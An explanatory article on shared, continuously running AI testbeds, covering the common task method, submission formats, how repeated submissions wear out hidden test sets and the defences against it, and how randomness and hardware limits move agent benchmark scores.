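# Shared, continuously running AI testbeds open to competing developers

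## What a shared, continuously running testbed is

A shared, continuously running testbed is a service that scores AI systems from competing developers on the same tasks and accepts new entries at any time. A government body or an industry consortium usually runs it. "Testbed" here covers the test data, the machines, the scoring software, the rules for taking part and the people who keep the service going. *Creating an AI Testbed for Government* (Huang, 2022) uses the word more loosely, for a facility where experts evaluate one type of technology with a variety of tools. Huang wanted the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to open one for the AI systems that federal agencies buy, with staff deciding case by case how to test each system. A shared testbed instead tests every system on the same material so that the scores can be compared.

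A developer submits a system, and a harness runs it on sequestered test data, which is hidden from all developers. The harness is the software that gives the system tasks, collects its answers and scores them. The score then goes on a leaderboard, the published table of results. The operator keeps the data secret because a machine-learning system that saw the test questions during training can score well by recall alone. NIST (2026) gives this risk, known as contamination, as a reason for keeping the data in-house in its new AI Technology Evaluation (AITE).

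### The common task method

The design descends from an arrangement that American research funders worked out for speech and language technology in the 1980s. Liberman (2018), in *Language resources, intelligence, and community*, traces it to a loss of credibility. John Pierce, the Bell Labs manager whose teams had invented the transistor, had accused AI engineers of building systems that did very little or flopped in obscure ways, and of living on glamour and deceit. When US support for language technology resumed in the mid-1980s, the sponsors built in safeguards, which Liberman calls the common task method:

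1. The organisers write a detailed task definition and evaluation plan in consultation with researchers, and publish it before the work begins.
2. NIST writes the scoring software and publishes that too.
3. Everyone receives the same training data and a practice test. NIST holds back a separate test set for periodic public evaluations.
4. When the results come out, the participants explain their methods to the sponsor and to one another.

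Fixing the metric in advance stops developers from picking a flattering one afterwards. A neutral scorer keeps them from grading their own work, and hidden test data makes memorising the practice material useless. The US defence research agency DARPA has organised most of its speech and language research this way since 1987, according to the meeting programme of the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS, 2011).

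Liberman reports that researchers complained that two tests a year was like being back in first grade, then began testing themselves every hour because the scoring software was public and automatic. Research groups joined without funding to take part in the exchange. In his summary, error rates generally fall by a fixed percentage each year towards a floor set by the task and the quality of the data. Liberman is an insider, from the Linguistic Data Consortium, and there is no control group to separate the method's effect from that of faster computers and larger data sets over the same decades. Still, the method gave funders something they could check.

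Requiring participants to explain their methods suits researchers who share a sponsor, but companies that compete for customers have good reason to refuse. A testbed for such companies therefore needs rules about who may keep what secret.

### From dated campaigns to ongoing evaluation

Tests under the common task method came in campaigns, or rounds with a deadline. An ongoing evaluation accepts submissions at any time. NIST had been testing face recognition every two to four years. Companies then began asking for more frequent tests because the technology was improving so fast, according to GCN (2018), a trade publication on government technology. NIST opened the ongoing version in February 2017, as Biometric Update's *NIST to launch ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test* had announced. That spring, it was returning results to developers in about ten days (NIST, 2017).

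The speed of continuous testing has drawbacks. In a campaign, every entry faces the same state of the test, and the organisers can bring new questions next time. A test that never closes uses the same hidden data for years, and developers learn a little about that data from every score. Operators therefore set a rate limit on how often each developer may submit; NIST's *Face Technology Evaluations* (2016) page allows one entry every four calendar months for most tracks. Over those years, machines also wear out and software needs updates. Versioning, which means numbering each state of the data, tasks and harness, links each score to the state that produced it. Operators can also freeze one system as a reference and run it again after each change. If its score moves, the testbed has shifted.

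### Three ways to submit

How much the operator can control depends on what the developer hands over.

A developer's submission can be as little as a file of predictions. The operator sends out the test questions without the answers, the developer runs the system on its own computers, and the operator scores the predictions. The developer does not have to share the code, the model or how much computing the system used. The operator controls little beyond the answer key and the scoring. Its staff cannot tell whether a person corrected the hard items before the file was submitted, and they cannot run the system again. The developer also has a copy of the test questions.

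A developer can instead submit software, usually in a container (a package holding a program and everything it needs to run the same way on another machine) or a virtual machine (a simulated computer). The operator runs it on its own hardware with the network cut off. This fixes the hardware and the time allowed, rules out human help and keeps the test questions private. The operator can also store the package and run it again in later years. The developer can still withhold source code and training data, but the operator has the finished program, so its secrecy depends on the operator's conduct and on how hard the package is to take apart. NIST's *FAQs* state that the agency will protect models submitted to AITE as controlled unclassified information, a US government category for sensitive but unclassified material. Developers have to package research code that tends to fail when they aren't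 there to fix it, and operators have to run programs they have no reason to trust.

The remaining option is to access the model through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another. The model stays on the developer's servers while the harness sends tasks over the network and records the replies. Companies already sell access to large language models this way, so it takes them little extra work, and they keep the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to themselves. But the developer's machines receive every question and could store it. The operator also cannot verify which model answered, or whether the same one will answer next month. One proposed remedy is attestation, a cryptographic proof of which software is running inside a protected machine. NIST also uses "API" for the calling conventions that a submitted face recognition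 program must follow, but that program runs at NIST.

### The case for bringing the algorithm to the data

Running other people's software is a lot of trouble. *Evaluation-as-a-Service* (Hanbury, Müller and colleagues, 2015), a white paper that grew out of a workshop on such tests, made the fullest early argument for doing it anyway. Organizers usually distributed the data and collected result files. The paper argued for keeping the data in place and sending the software to it, and named three kinds of data for which distribution fails.

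Some data are too large to distribute easily. A realistic test of web search could need petabytes, and organisers were sending hard disks through the post. Other data are confidential or legally restricted. For example, the law generally permits the release of anonymised medical records, but at scale only software can anonymise them, and the data's owners usually do not trust it. Twitter's terms forbade passing on tweets, and companies had stopped sharing search logs after AOL's 2006 release ended in a debacle. Data can also change too fast. A company that recommends news articles cares little how a system performs on last year's news.

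Two of their complaints apply even to small and harmless data sets. When participants submit result files instead of programs, nobody can rerun the experiment, and the test questions become public early. The organisers of a long-running series of language-processing contests gradually discovered the first problem. They had never collected the participants' programs, and the chance of obtaining one fell quickly as researchers moved on to other jobs.

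In practice, the three ways to submit overlapped. NewsREEL, a news recommendation contest, sent live requests from real readers to participants' own servers, which is access through an API. Network delay reduced the time left for computing an answer, so the company behind the contest offered to host participants' programs in its own data centre. Continuous operation was rare. Nine of the eleven initiatives that Hanbury and colleagues compared worked only to fixed deadlines.

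They described several drawbacks. Participants had to reinstall everything on an unfamiliar machine, which might lack the graphics processors their method needed or block access to the licence server their tools used. Some felt they had less control without the data in front of them, and well-known groups stayed away from contests they might lose. Organisers were liable for security and paid for virtual machines that participants left idle. Funding often ended with the project, although someone still had to pay to maintain the data set.

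Several of the contributors ran the initiatives they describe, so the paper records organisers' experience and offers no controlled comparison of the two approaches. One of its two success stories doesn't fit its thesis well. The US National Library of Medicine credited a contest called BioASQ with helping to improve the accuracy of its automatic indexing by 4.5%, but BioASQ's participants downloaded the articles and uploaded result files. They couldn't look up the answers because the articles were new and the library's staff had not yet indexed them. A peer-reviewed revision, *Evaluation-as-a-Service* (Hanbury, Hopfgartner and colleagues, 2018), repeated the observation that all major organisers still distributed their data. The diagnosis of the three data problems still seems sound, but at that point it was mostly a matter of judgment whether the benefits of the proposed solution outweighed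 its drawbacks.

### Four properties, and a case where they conflict

A testbed that is to serve rivals for years needs to be reproducible, available, fair and auditable.

A testbed is reproducible if the same submission, run again on the same version, gets the same score. For a 2017 face recognition prize, NIST applied the strictest form of this standard, requiring its own run of an algorithm to produce outputs identical to the developer's. Many current AI systems give varying answers to the same question, so the standard for them has to be looser, with scores matching within a stated margin.

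A testbed is available if developers can submit whenever the rules allow, get results while they are still useful, and count on the service existing some years from now. It is fair if every developer gets the same data, computing resources, rules and information, and nobody gets extra attempts or early notice. It is auditable if an outsider can check how a score was produced without relying on the operator's word. This requires an audit trail that records which version each submission ran on, its answers, and who changed what.

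The goals of a shared testbed conflict with each other. Hidden data protects fairness but makes auditing harder, because outside auditors cannot see the questions either. Repairs cause a less obvious conflict. Suppose a testbed has 100 tasks, and system A scores 82 in March. In May the operator finds and corrects errors in the answer key for five tasks. In June, system B scores 85 and takes first place. But A had answered four of those five tasks correctly and lost a point each time, so it would score 86 under the corrected key. The repair improved the test's validity, meaning how well the score reflects the ability it is supposed to measure, but it made the old and new scores incomparable.

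The operator's options depend on what A's developer submitted. Since only the answer key changed, saved answers are enough to rescore A. If the operator had reworded the questions, someone would have to run A again, which is easy with a stored container but impossible if A was available only through an API that its developer has since retired. Hanbury and colleagues pictured a service that would automatically re-evaluate all earlier entries whenever the answer data grew. Using version numbers alone is simpler and keeps readers from comparing 82 with 85, but it doesn't show which system is better.

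### Open to whom

"Open" has at least three meanings here, and a testbed can be open in any one of these senses without the others. A testbed is open to all developers if anyone who accepts the rules may enter. NIST's *Concept, Evaluation Plan and API* for face recognition admits any organisation worldwide, free of charge. Open source means that anyone may read and reuse a program's code, which can apply to the harness, the submissions, both or neither. Entrants to a NIST challenge on generative AI must own their algorithms or have the owner's permission to use them, but this condition doesn't cover publishing the code. NIST's *AITE Overview* lists whether each model is open source. Public data means that anyone may download the data, but the test set of a shared testbed is normally not public. The common task method already combined a public scoring program and public training data with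 a hidden test.

The table shows the main testbeds whose records and rules provide evidence on all this.

| Testbed | Who runs it | Since | What a developer submits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face recognition test (FRTE, formerly FRVT) | NIST | 2017 in its ongoing form | Software that NIST runs |
| AITE, for AI models in general | NIST | July 2026 | A model that fits NIST's interface |
| TrojAI test server, for detectors of hidden backdoors in AI models | NIST, for IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency | 2020 | A container |
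| MLPerf, for the speed of AI hardware and software | MLCommons, an industry consortium | 2018 | Results from the developer's own machines, with the code |
| TIRA, a platform for academic contests | University researchers in Germany | 2012 | Software |

MLPerf and TIRA fit the definition only loosely, because MLPerf holds dated rounds on published tasks and most contests on TIRA have had deadlines. But both have dealt with problems that any ongoing test runs into. MLPerf has dealt with how rivals check each other's results, and TIRA with how to preserve software for later runs.

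Several kinds of evidence show how well such services hold up, and each has limits. Mathematical theory can prove how quickly repeated submissions could make a hidden test unreliable, but only under stated assumptions about how developers use their scores, which real developers may not match. Repeated runs measure how much a score moves when nobody has deliberately changed anything, but only for the systems and tasks that somebody tried. Operating records cover years of real use, which no experiment does, but operators write most of them, and a testbed that closed early leaves few. A consortium's rules show what competitors were willing to agree to, but reveal little about how often anyone broke the agreement. Audits find faulty tasks, and their counts are best read as a minimum where auditors checked only part of a test. A case report proves that a particular failure can happen but gives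 almost no idea how often it does. Technical pilots establish that a method can work at small scale with volunteer partners, but not what it would cost in daily use.

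## Theory: how repeated submission wears out a hidden test

A hidden test can wear out even if no question leaves the operator's machines. Each score reveals a little about the hidden data, and a developer who submits often enough can raise the score without improving the system. How fast this can happen depends mainly on the number of test items, the number of submissions and the amount of feedback from each submission.

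### How scores give away the test

A test score estimates how often a system is right on some kind of material, using only the n items in the test. If the system's true accuracy on that material is p and the items are independent draws from it, the score typically misses p by about √(p(1 − p)/n), which is called the standard error. For a system that is right 90% of the time, the standard error is 0.3 percentage points on 10,000 items and 0.55 points on 3,000. Halving it takes four times as many items.

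Testing many systems does little harm if the developers finish all of them before seeing any score. The chance that at least one of k scores misses its true value by more than ε is then at most 2k·exp(−2ε²n), where n is the number of test items. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) starts from this standard bound. With 10,000 items, 15 scores are all within 1.8 points of their true values with 95% confidence, and the margin grows only to 2.3 points for 1,500 scores.

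The bound no longer applies when a developer designs each system after seeing how the earlier ones scored, a case that *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021) contrasts with one-off testing. Suppose a developer tries a small change that makes the system neither better nor worse overall. The change will still win or lose a few test items by chance. The developer keeps the change and builds on it if the score goes up, and drops it if the score goes down. After many rounds, the system has accumulated changes that suit the accidental features of these n items, so its score has risen without any gain in true accuracy. This is adaptive overfitting, and it doesn't require bad faith. Reporting the best of many scores is a milder version of the same mistake, as the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) explains.

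Blum and Hardt show how far an attacker could push this. On a test with n yes-or-no items, the attacker submits k files of random guesses, discards those that score below 50%, and builds a final file by majority vote among the rest. Each remaining file agrees with the hidden answers slightly more often than chance, and the vote adds up these slight advantages. The final file is no better than chance on new items, but its score on the test exceeds 50% by an amount of order √(k/n). With 400 submissions and 4,000 items, it would score about 57%, while the best of the 400 random files would score only about 52%.

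### Rationing submissions

The simplest defence is to limit the number of submissions, k. NIST, for example, allows a developer one face recognition entry every four months, or at most 15 in five years. Suppose all 15 systems are right 90% of the time and their errors are independent. The best of the 15 scores would on average be about 1.7 standard errors above their true accuracy, which is about 0.5 percentage points on a test of 10,000 items and about 1 point on a test of 3,000.

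With few submissions, a deliberate attack would gain hardly more than luck. On a yes-or-no test of 10,000 items, taking the majority vote of 15 random files gains about 0.9 points, as would the luckiest single file. Adaptive choices become much more dangerous than luck only after hundreds of submissions. But half a point of luck is enough to decide who comes first if the leading systems differ by a tenth of a point.

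The independence assumption is unrealistic, since successive versions of one developer's system tend to fail on the same items. All versions therefore share part of the luck in their scores, and only the part that differs between them can make one version look better than another. If ρ is the correlation between two versions' errors, the bias from picking the best is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). At a correlation of 0.75, the 0.5 points shrink to about 0.25 and the 1 point to about 0.5. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) takes its title from this effect. Blum and Hardt saw the same kind of correlation among the top 50 entries of a real contest, whose scores rose and fell together across different splits of the test data. The shared luck remains, however, so if the test happens to contain few of the items on which this developer's system tends to fail, all 15 scores will be too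 high.

Rationing limits each developer's submissions but not the total across the leaderboard. If 100 developers each used their 15 submissions on equally good systems with independent errors, the top entry of the 1,500 would score about 1 point too high on a 10,000-item test. A company that can enter under several names, or test many private variants of a model as some have done on one public leaderboard, avoids the limit altogether. Rationing therefore depends on how well the operator can tell who is behind each submission.

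### Blurring the feedback

The operator can also let developers submit often and tell them less each time. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, proposed a method called the reusable holdout ("holdout" is the statistical name for a test set kept apart from the training data). It works as follows:

1. The developer measures a system's accuracy on the training data and asks for confirmation.
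2. An algorithm compares that figure with the accuracy on the hidden test.
3. If the two are close, the developer learns only that they are close.
4. If they are far apart, the system has overfitted, and the developer receives the hidden accuracy with a carefully chosen amount of random noise added.

The guarantee rests on differential privacy. An algorithm is differentially private if swapping any single item in the data would barely change its output, so its feedback can't reveal the quirks of individual test items. The number of questions the method can answer grows exponentially with n, as long as the developer doesn't overfit more than about n² times.

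Dwork and colleagues tested the method on synthetic data. It does not fit a shared testbed well, because the operator usually lacks the developer's training data and has no reason to trust the figures the developer reports about it. Buyers who consult a leaderboard also want a number, and an answer of "close to what the developer claimed" is useful to them only if the developer has published the claim.

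Their second idea is easier to apply here. If all the feedback so far fits into b bits, at most 2^b different feedback histories could have shaped the next submission. The ordinary bound for systems chosen in advance then holds again, with its failure probability multiplied by at most 2^b. An operator can therefore limit how much a developer adapts to the test by giving less feedback.

Blum and Hardt's Ladder is built on this kind of counting. It gives up on reporting an accurate score for every submission and keeps track only of the best one so far:

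1. The operator chooses a step size η, say one percentage point.
2. When a submission arrives, the operator computes its error rate on the hidden test.
3. If the error rate is lower than the developer's previous best by more than η, the operator publishes it, rounded to the nearest multiple of η.
4. Otherwise the operator repeats the previous best.

An error rate lies between 0 and 1, so it can fall by η only about 1/η times. However many submissions a developer makes, all but about 1/η of them get the uninformative reply, which keeps the number of possible histories small. With a suitable η, the published best differs from the true best by at most the order of (log(kn)/n)^(1/3). This bound grows only logarithmically with the number of submissions k, while the error of an unprotected leaderboard can grow with √k. Blum and Hardt also prove that no method can reduce the error below the order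 of √(log k/n).

The theorem's guarantee is weak at realistic sizes. For 15 submissions on 10,000 items, it ensures only that the published best score is within about 14 points of the true value, at 95% confidence. That is too loose to rank rivals who are a point apart. The theorem explains why a Ladder resists wear, but an operator would have to decide whether to use one based on how it behaves in tests.

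Tests of the Ladder are fairly encouraging. Blum and Hardt ran a version without a preset step size, which publishes a new score only if the improvement is large compared with the item-by-item differences between the new system and the old best. Under the majority-vote attack on 4,000 items, ordinary scores soon drifted far from the true values, while the Ladder's scores stayed within the range expected from chance. They then replayed 1,785 real submissions to a photo-quality contest on Kaggle, a company that hosts machine-learning competitions. The Ladder did little harm there, as its ranking differed from the original only by a few swaps among the top ten. But the contest had seen little overfitting, so the replay can't show that the Ladder would have prevented any.

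Multiple accounts weaken the Ladder too. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the amount of test data the Ladder needs grows in proportion to the number of accounts one participant holds. The Ladder also never publishes a worse score, so a developer who submits a smaller, cheaper model that scores lower gets the old best score back. This matters more for a standing service than for a contest, because buyers would want to see how the cheaper model did. Running a separate Ladder for each product would solve this, but each one would in effect be another account and would increase the amount of test data needed.

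### Refreshing the data

If the hidden items change, what a developer has learned about the old ones loses its value. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) recommends keeping several test sets and, after each round of a benchmark series, turning the used one into a validation set, which developers may use for tuning. An ongoing evaluation has no rounds, so its operator would have to replace part of the data on a schedule and number each version. Outsiders can then inspect the retired items for mistakes.

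The most complete example comes from biology. Every week since 2012, CAMEO (Continuous Automated Model EvaluatiOn) has tested programs that predict the three-dimensional structure of proteins. On Saturdays the Protein Data Bank, the public archive of such structures, announces the composition of the molecules whose structures it is about to publish. CAMEO selects the interesting ones and sends them to all participating servers at once. The servers have to reply before Wednesday at 00:00 UTC, when the archive publishes the structures and CAMEO can begin scoring. For most of that time, the structures are known only to the laboratories that produced them. BioASQ, the indexing contest that Hanbury and colleagues described, used a similar method.

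The supply of test items is large. Robin, Škrinjar and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Single Chains*, count 12,205 targets in 76 weeks, or about 160 a week. They argue that static test sets soon end up in training data. AlphaFold 3, a leading prediction program, placed about 40% of drug-like molecules correctly in CAMEO, well below its reported rate on PoseBusters, a static test set. It was also more accurate on targets that resembled structures available for its training. Memorising may explain part of the drop, but the new targets may also be harder than the old ones.

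Fresh data make it harder to compare scores from different dates. CAMEO lets users compare servers only on targets that all of them attempted, which can shrink the sample a lot. A comparison of AlphaFold 3 with three other servers on protein complexes used 516 of 3,402 targets. CAMEO also runs fixed baseline programs on the incoming targets for reference and encourages participants to keep old versions of their servers running.

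Replacing the test data regularly requires somebody else to produce new answers on a schedule. Laboratories determine protein structures anyway, but nobody publishes a weekly batch of expert-checked questions for language models as a by-product of other work. A fresh set can be very small. *Accurate De Novo Prediction of Protein Contact Map by Ultra-Deep Learning Model* reports that CAMEO released only 41 hard targets in about two months of 2016. On 41 pass-or-fail items, a success rate near 50% has a standard error of almost 8 percentage points. An operator who replaces the data too often therefore removes a small bias but adds a lot of noise.

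### What happened in real competitions

The theory describes how much developers could overfit if they used their feedback in the worst possible way. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) examined how much overfitting actually occurred in 120 Kaggle competitions. Kaggle splits each test set into two parts. Participants see their scores on the public part throughout the competition, and their scores on the private part determine the winner. If participants had overfitted to the public part, their public scores would be higher than their private ones.

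Repeated submission mostly did not wear out the hidden tests in the competitions that Roelofs and colleagues studied. In the competition with the most entries, participants made 35,247 submissions, scored on about 249,000 public items. A single attacker with that many submissions could have used the majority-vote trick to raise the public score of a file of random guesses by more than 8 points. The real submissions scored almost the same on the public and private parts. Across 34 competitions that used plain accuracy, the average gap between the two scores was usually within 2 points and about as often negative as positive. Five competitions had larger gaps, which Roelofs and colleagues trace to other faults: one had a split that wasn't random, one drew its data from only seven people, and three had a public or private part of roughly 200 items or fewer.

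The best entries showed some signs of mild overfitting. In one large competition, the top 10% of submissions scored about 1 point higher on the public part than on the private part. In many competitions, the gap between the two parts was also larger than chance alone would explain, though the statistical check assumed independent entries, which Kaggle entries aren't. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 test items as a reasonable minimum. They also doubt that limiting test reuse makes machine learning more reliable.

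That last doubt doesn't carry over well to a standing testbed. Kaggle already limited submissions, as Blum and Hardt point out, so its record can't show what happens without a limit. Kaggle participants also knew that the private part of the test data would decide the prize, which gave them a reason not to optimize for the public score. In an ongoing evaluation, the score on the reused data is the final score, and companies advertise with it. Detectors of hidden backdoors did overfit measurably on the TrojAI test server.

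Later work has mostly confirmed that ordinary reuse does limited harm. When researchers built new test sets for well-known image benchmarks, accuracy shifted but the order of the systems largely held. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) treats both this result and the Kaggle study's as surprising. Software that automatically searches for a program's best settings can overfit in a similar way, but *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) found no such overfitting in about 60% of search runs and some in the other 40%. One explanation for the limited harm, among those collected in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026), is that hidden labels are harder to extract from scores when each item has many possible answers instead of two. Another is based on how much information it would take to describe a system to an expert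 who knows the field but has seen nothing that could have leaked from the test. A system with a short description can't have absorbed much of the test. Blum and Hardt's explanation is that developers who react only to clear improvements over the previous best are running a Ladder without knowing it.

Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, show where that last explanation may fail. Leaderboards for language models often report a score for each of several tasks, and a model that is mediocre overall can still set a record on some weighting of the tasks. A submission can therefore be the best so far in many ways, and each one reveals information about the test. For a fixed number of criteria, the test size needed to track the best scores over k submissions grows only with log k, as it would if developers ignored their feedback. Once the number of criteria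 is of order log k, the test has to grow with √k. For a thousand submissions log k is about 7, so a leaderboard with a dozen criteria might already need the larger test, though the theorem leaves the constant open.

They also tried an attack on saved results from four language-model benchmarks. Each submission was a router, a program that passes every prompt to one of two existing models chosen at random, and a majority vote combined the routers into a final entry. They scored that entry on the reused items and on items they had held back. When the attacker saw only new records in the overall score, the gap between the two scores at the 90th percentile of trials averaged 4.1 points, and the attacker wrongly took first place in just under half of the trials. When the attacker saw the task scores of every entry that no earlier entry had beaten on every task, the gap averaged 8.4 points and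 the rate of false wins rose to 95%. On one benchmark, Stanford's HELM Lite, that rate rose from 1% to 99%.

The attack used 2,048 submissions on one benchmark and 32,768 on each of the others. A developer limited to 15 has far too few, so the result is mainly a concern for testbeds that publish detailed scores without strictly limiting submissions. Allouah and Duchi leave open how often ordinary development runs into the problem, but they mention the commercial stakes, which give developers more reason to try such an attack than Kaggle participants had.

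Test questions can also leak more directly, through a language model's training data. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that, across 20 benchmarks, some base models (models before the final stages of training) could reproduce complete test questions and reference answers that were absent from their input. Giving no credit for those items changed the ranking of the models. Rationing or blurring scores does not prevent this kind of leak, so the operator has to keep the questions secret or replace them.

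### Accuracy on these questions, or on questions like them

So far "true accuracy" has meant accuracy on all material of the same kind as the test. On many leaderboards, it is unclear whether "accuracy" means this or only the share of the test's questions that a system got right. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, NIST AI 800-3, February 2026) distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the fixed set of questions in the test, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on all the questions that could have been in it.

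If a system always gives the same answer to the same question, one run measures its benchmark accuracy exactly. Repeating the run doesn't reduce the uncertainty about its generalized accuracy, because that uncertainty comes from the choice of questions. With 200 questions and a score of 90%, the standard error of the generalized accuracy estimate is about 2 points.

Keller and colleagues evaluated 22 language models on three public benchmarks. NIST's *New Report*, which summarizes the work, notes that some pairs of models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. It also notes that evaluators often report too wide a margin for benchmark accuracy because they divide the standard deviation of the item scores by √n, which is valid only for generalized accuracy.

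Keller and colleagues recommend a generalized linear mixed model, which estimates the chance of a correct answer from the system's ability and the question's difficulty, treating the questions as a sample from a larger pool. It gave narrower margins of error than simple averaging but requires more assumptions about the data. It also separates variation between questions from variation between attempts at the same question. A group of models averaged about 83% on two tasks from the BIG-Bench Hard benchmark. On the task that uses small data tables, the models were fairly consistent on each question but did much better on some questions than on others. On the task about logical fallacies, their results on the same question varied more from one attempt to the next. An operator with money for more testing should probably add questions in the first case and run the same questions more times in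 the second.

Anyone ranking developers has to decide what first place means. If it only means that system A beat system B on version 3 of the test, benchmark accuracy is enough. But a buyer usually wants to know whether A is better at this kind of task, which requires generalized accuracy and a margin of error for the difference between A and B. That margin can be narrow if the two systems fail on the same items. Even so, many places on a leaderboard mean little. Blum and Hardt compared the top entry of the photo-quality contest with the nine below it on 8,400 fresh items and found that only two of the nine differed significantly from it after they corrected for multiple comparisons.

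Neither kind of margin accounts for adaptive overfitting. Both assume that nobody shaped the system to fit these questions, which becomes less plausible with every year a test stays in use. An operator can check by running stored submissions on a new set of similar questions. If recent systems lose more points than older ones, the old test has probably worn out.

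## Repeated runs: does the same system get the same score twice?

The formulas for luck and overfitting treat a system's answers as fixed, so only the choice of test items is left to chance. But many current AI systems give different answers to the same item when run again, and a score also depends on the machine the system runs on and the software around it. To measure these effects, researchers rerun the same system, changing either nothing or one part of the testbed at a time.

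### Randomness at fixed settings

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and a setting called temperature controls how often it picks one that isn't the most probable. At temperature 0 it always picks the most probable token, so in theory the same prompt produces the same answer.

Real servers don't always give the same answer to the same prompt. Computers round numbers, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. The order depends on the hardware and on how many requests the server handles together. If two tokens are almost equally probable, the rounding difference can decide which one the model picks. Every later token depends on the earlier ones, so the two answers diverge from there.

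Repeated runs matter most for agents, programs in which a language model works through a task in many steps using tools such as a command line. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured how much scores vary between runs on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real requests for changes to open-source software, where automated tests decide whether the agent's solution works. They combined three models with two scaffolds (the prompts, tools and control logic that turn a model into an agent). They ran each of the six pairs ten times at temperature 0 and ten times at the temperature the model's developer recommends, for a total of 60,000 attempts.

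In each of the twelve set-ups, the best of the ten runs beat the worst by 2.2 to 6.0 points. The standard deviation between runs ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5. At temperature 0, Qwen3-32B scored from 19.8% to 25.2% with one of the scaffolds. Temperature 0 didn't narrow the spread for any pairing of model and scaffold, and it widened the spread for some, although ten runs give only a rough estimate. Two of the models ran on the researchers' own machines and the third through its developer's API. Scores varied in both cases, so running a model in-house doesn't by itself make results repeatable.

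A small difference in wording can lead to a different result, even at temperature 0. In one pair of runs, the task was to add a feature to Django, a web framework. The runs were identical for 93 tokens, and then the model worded its next step differently. In one run it looked in a single file and put its change in the wrong place, which broke the program. In the other it searched the whole directory, found the right place and solved the task. For another model, temperature 0 only delayed the first difference between two runs, typically from token 5 under the recommended temperature to token 56.

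*WatchPoint* (2026), a paper on web-development agents, contains an accidental experiment of the same kind. Two of its set-ups used the same coding model at temperature 0 and differed only in the feedback a simulated user gave after a failed first attempt. The first attempts should therefore have matched, but 113 of 980 tasks (11.5%) flipped between pass and fail. If each flip is equally likely to go either way, most cancel out in the total, and the overall score would typically move by about 11 tasks, or 1.1 points. Flips cancel much less in small groups of tasks. The 980 tasks came from 50 projects with about 20 tasks each, and 27 of the projects got different scores in the two runs. With a second model, one project fell from 60% to 25%. A leaderboard that breaks results down by category will show a lot of this noise.

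Some developers report only their best run. *Lita* (2025), a paper on a lightweight coding agent, notes that results still vary at temperature 0 and therefore reports the highest score from four runs. On average, the best of four runs is about one standard deviation above the mean, which would be 1.5 points at the median standard deviation that Bjarnason and colleagues found. A shared testbed can prevent this by fixing the number of runs in advance and publishing their average.

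Repeated runs also show how consistently an agent solves the same tasks, which an average score hides. One agent that Bjarnason and colleagues tested solved 34.4% of tasks on a typical single attempt. They estimate that it would solve 52.9% at least once in five attempts, but only 15.5% in all five. The 52.9% figure would matter to a buyer who can check the output and try again, and the 15.5% figure to one who needs the job done correctly every time.

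### Detecting a shift with a reference system

Random variation makes it harder for an operator to tell whether an update has changed the testbed. Suppose a frozen reference system solves 70% of 500 tasks before a software update and 67% after it. The drop could come from a change in the testbed or from random variation.

If the system had an independent 70% chance of solving each task, the standard error of one 500-task run would be √(0.7 × 0.3/500), or about 2 points. That is an upper limit, because the tasks stay the same and the system almost always solves some and almost never solves others. The difference between two runs has a standard error √2 times as large, so at most 2.9 points. Chance alone could therefore produce a drop of about 3 points, and the operator can't tell from one run before the update and one after it whether the update lowered the score.

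Averaging over eight runs on each side divides the error by √8, to about 1 point, so a true shift of 3 points would usually be detectable. The table gives the chance that such a shift would be statistically significant at the 5% level, first with the upper limit and then with a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs.

| Runs before and after the update | Standard error of the difference (upper limit) | Chance of detecting a 3-point shift (upper limit) | Chance of detecting it if runs vary by 1.5 points |
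|---|---|---|---|
| 1 each | 2.9 points | 18% | 29% |
| 4 each | 1.4 points | 54% | 81% |
| 8 each | 1.0 points | 83% | 98% |

Smaller shifts take many more runs to detect. At a standard deviation of 1.5 points, Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that an evaluator needs 9 runs on each side to have an 80% chance of detecting a 2-point difference, and 36 to detect a 1-point difference. An operator can reduce the number of runs needed after an update by running the reference system many times beforehand, in quiet periods. Once the average before the update is well known, four runs after it give about the same precision as eight on each side.

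None of this is necessary for software that always gives the same output. A face recognition program of that kind needs only one rerun, because any change in its output is a sign that something in the testbed has changed.

### Memory, processor and time limits

The machine a test runs on can change a score by more than randomness does. The clearest evidence is *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. The study began when Anthropic's scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of tasks that agents carry out at a computer's command line, didn't match the public leaderboard. As many as 6% of the tasks in Anthropic's runs were failing because containers crashed, mostly for reasons unrelated to the model.

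The benchmark recommends an amount of memory and processing power for each task. Anthropic's machines gave each container exactly that amount and stopped it as soon as it used more, so a momentary memory spike ended the attempt. The company that hosts the containers for the public leaderboard followed the same specification but allowed brief overruns.

Anthropic then ran the benchmark under six settings, from strict enforcement to no limit at all, with the same Claude model, harness and tasks. Without limits the model scored 6 points higher than under strict enforcement. The gain came in two stages:

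- Up to three times the recommended resources, crashes fell from 5.8% of tasks to 2.1%, but the score didn't change by more than chance. Most of the attempts that had crashed were going to fail anyway.
- Beyond that point, crashes fell by only another 1.6 points, while the score rose by almost 4. The agent could now use methods that need a lot of memory, such as installing large software packages.

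On one statistical task, some models began by installing the standard Python packages for data analysis. Under tight memory limits, their containers ran out of memory before they had written any of the solution. Other models wrote the math from scratch and needed little memory. The operator's choice of limit therefore helps determine which competitor wins, even if the same limit applies to everyone.

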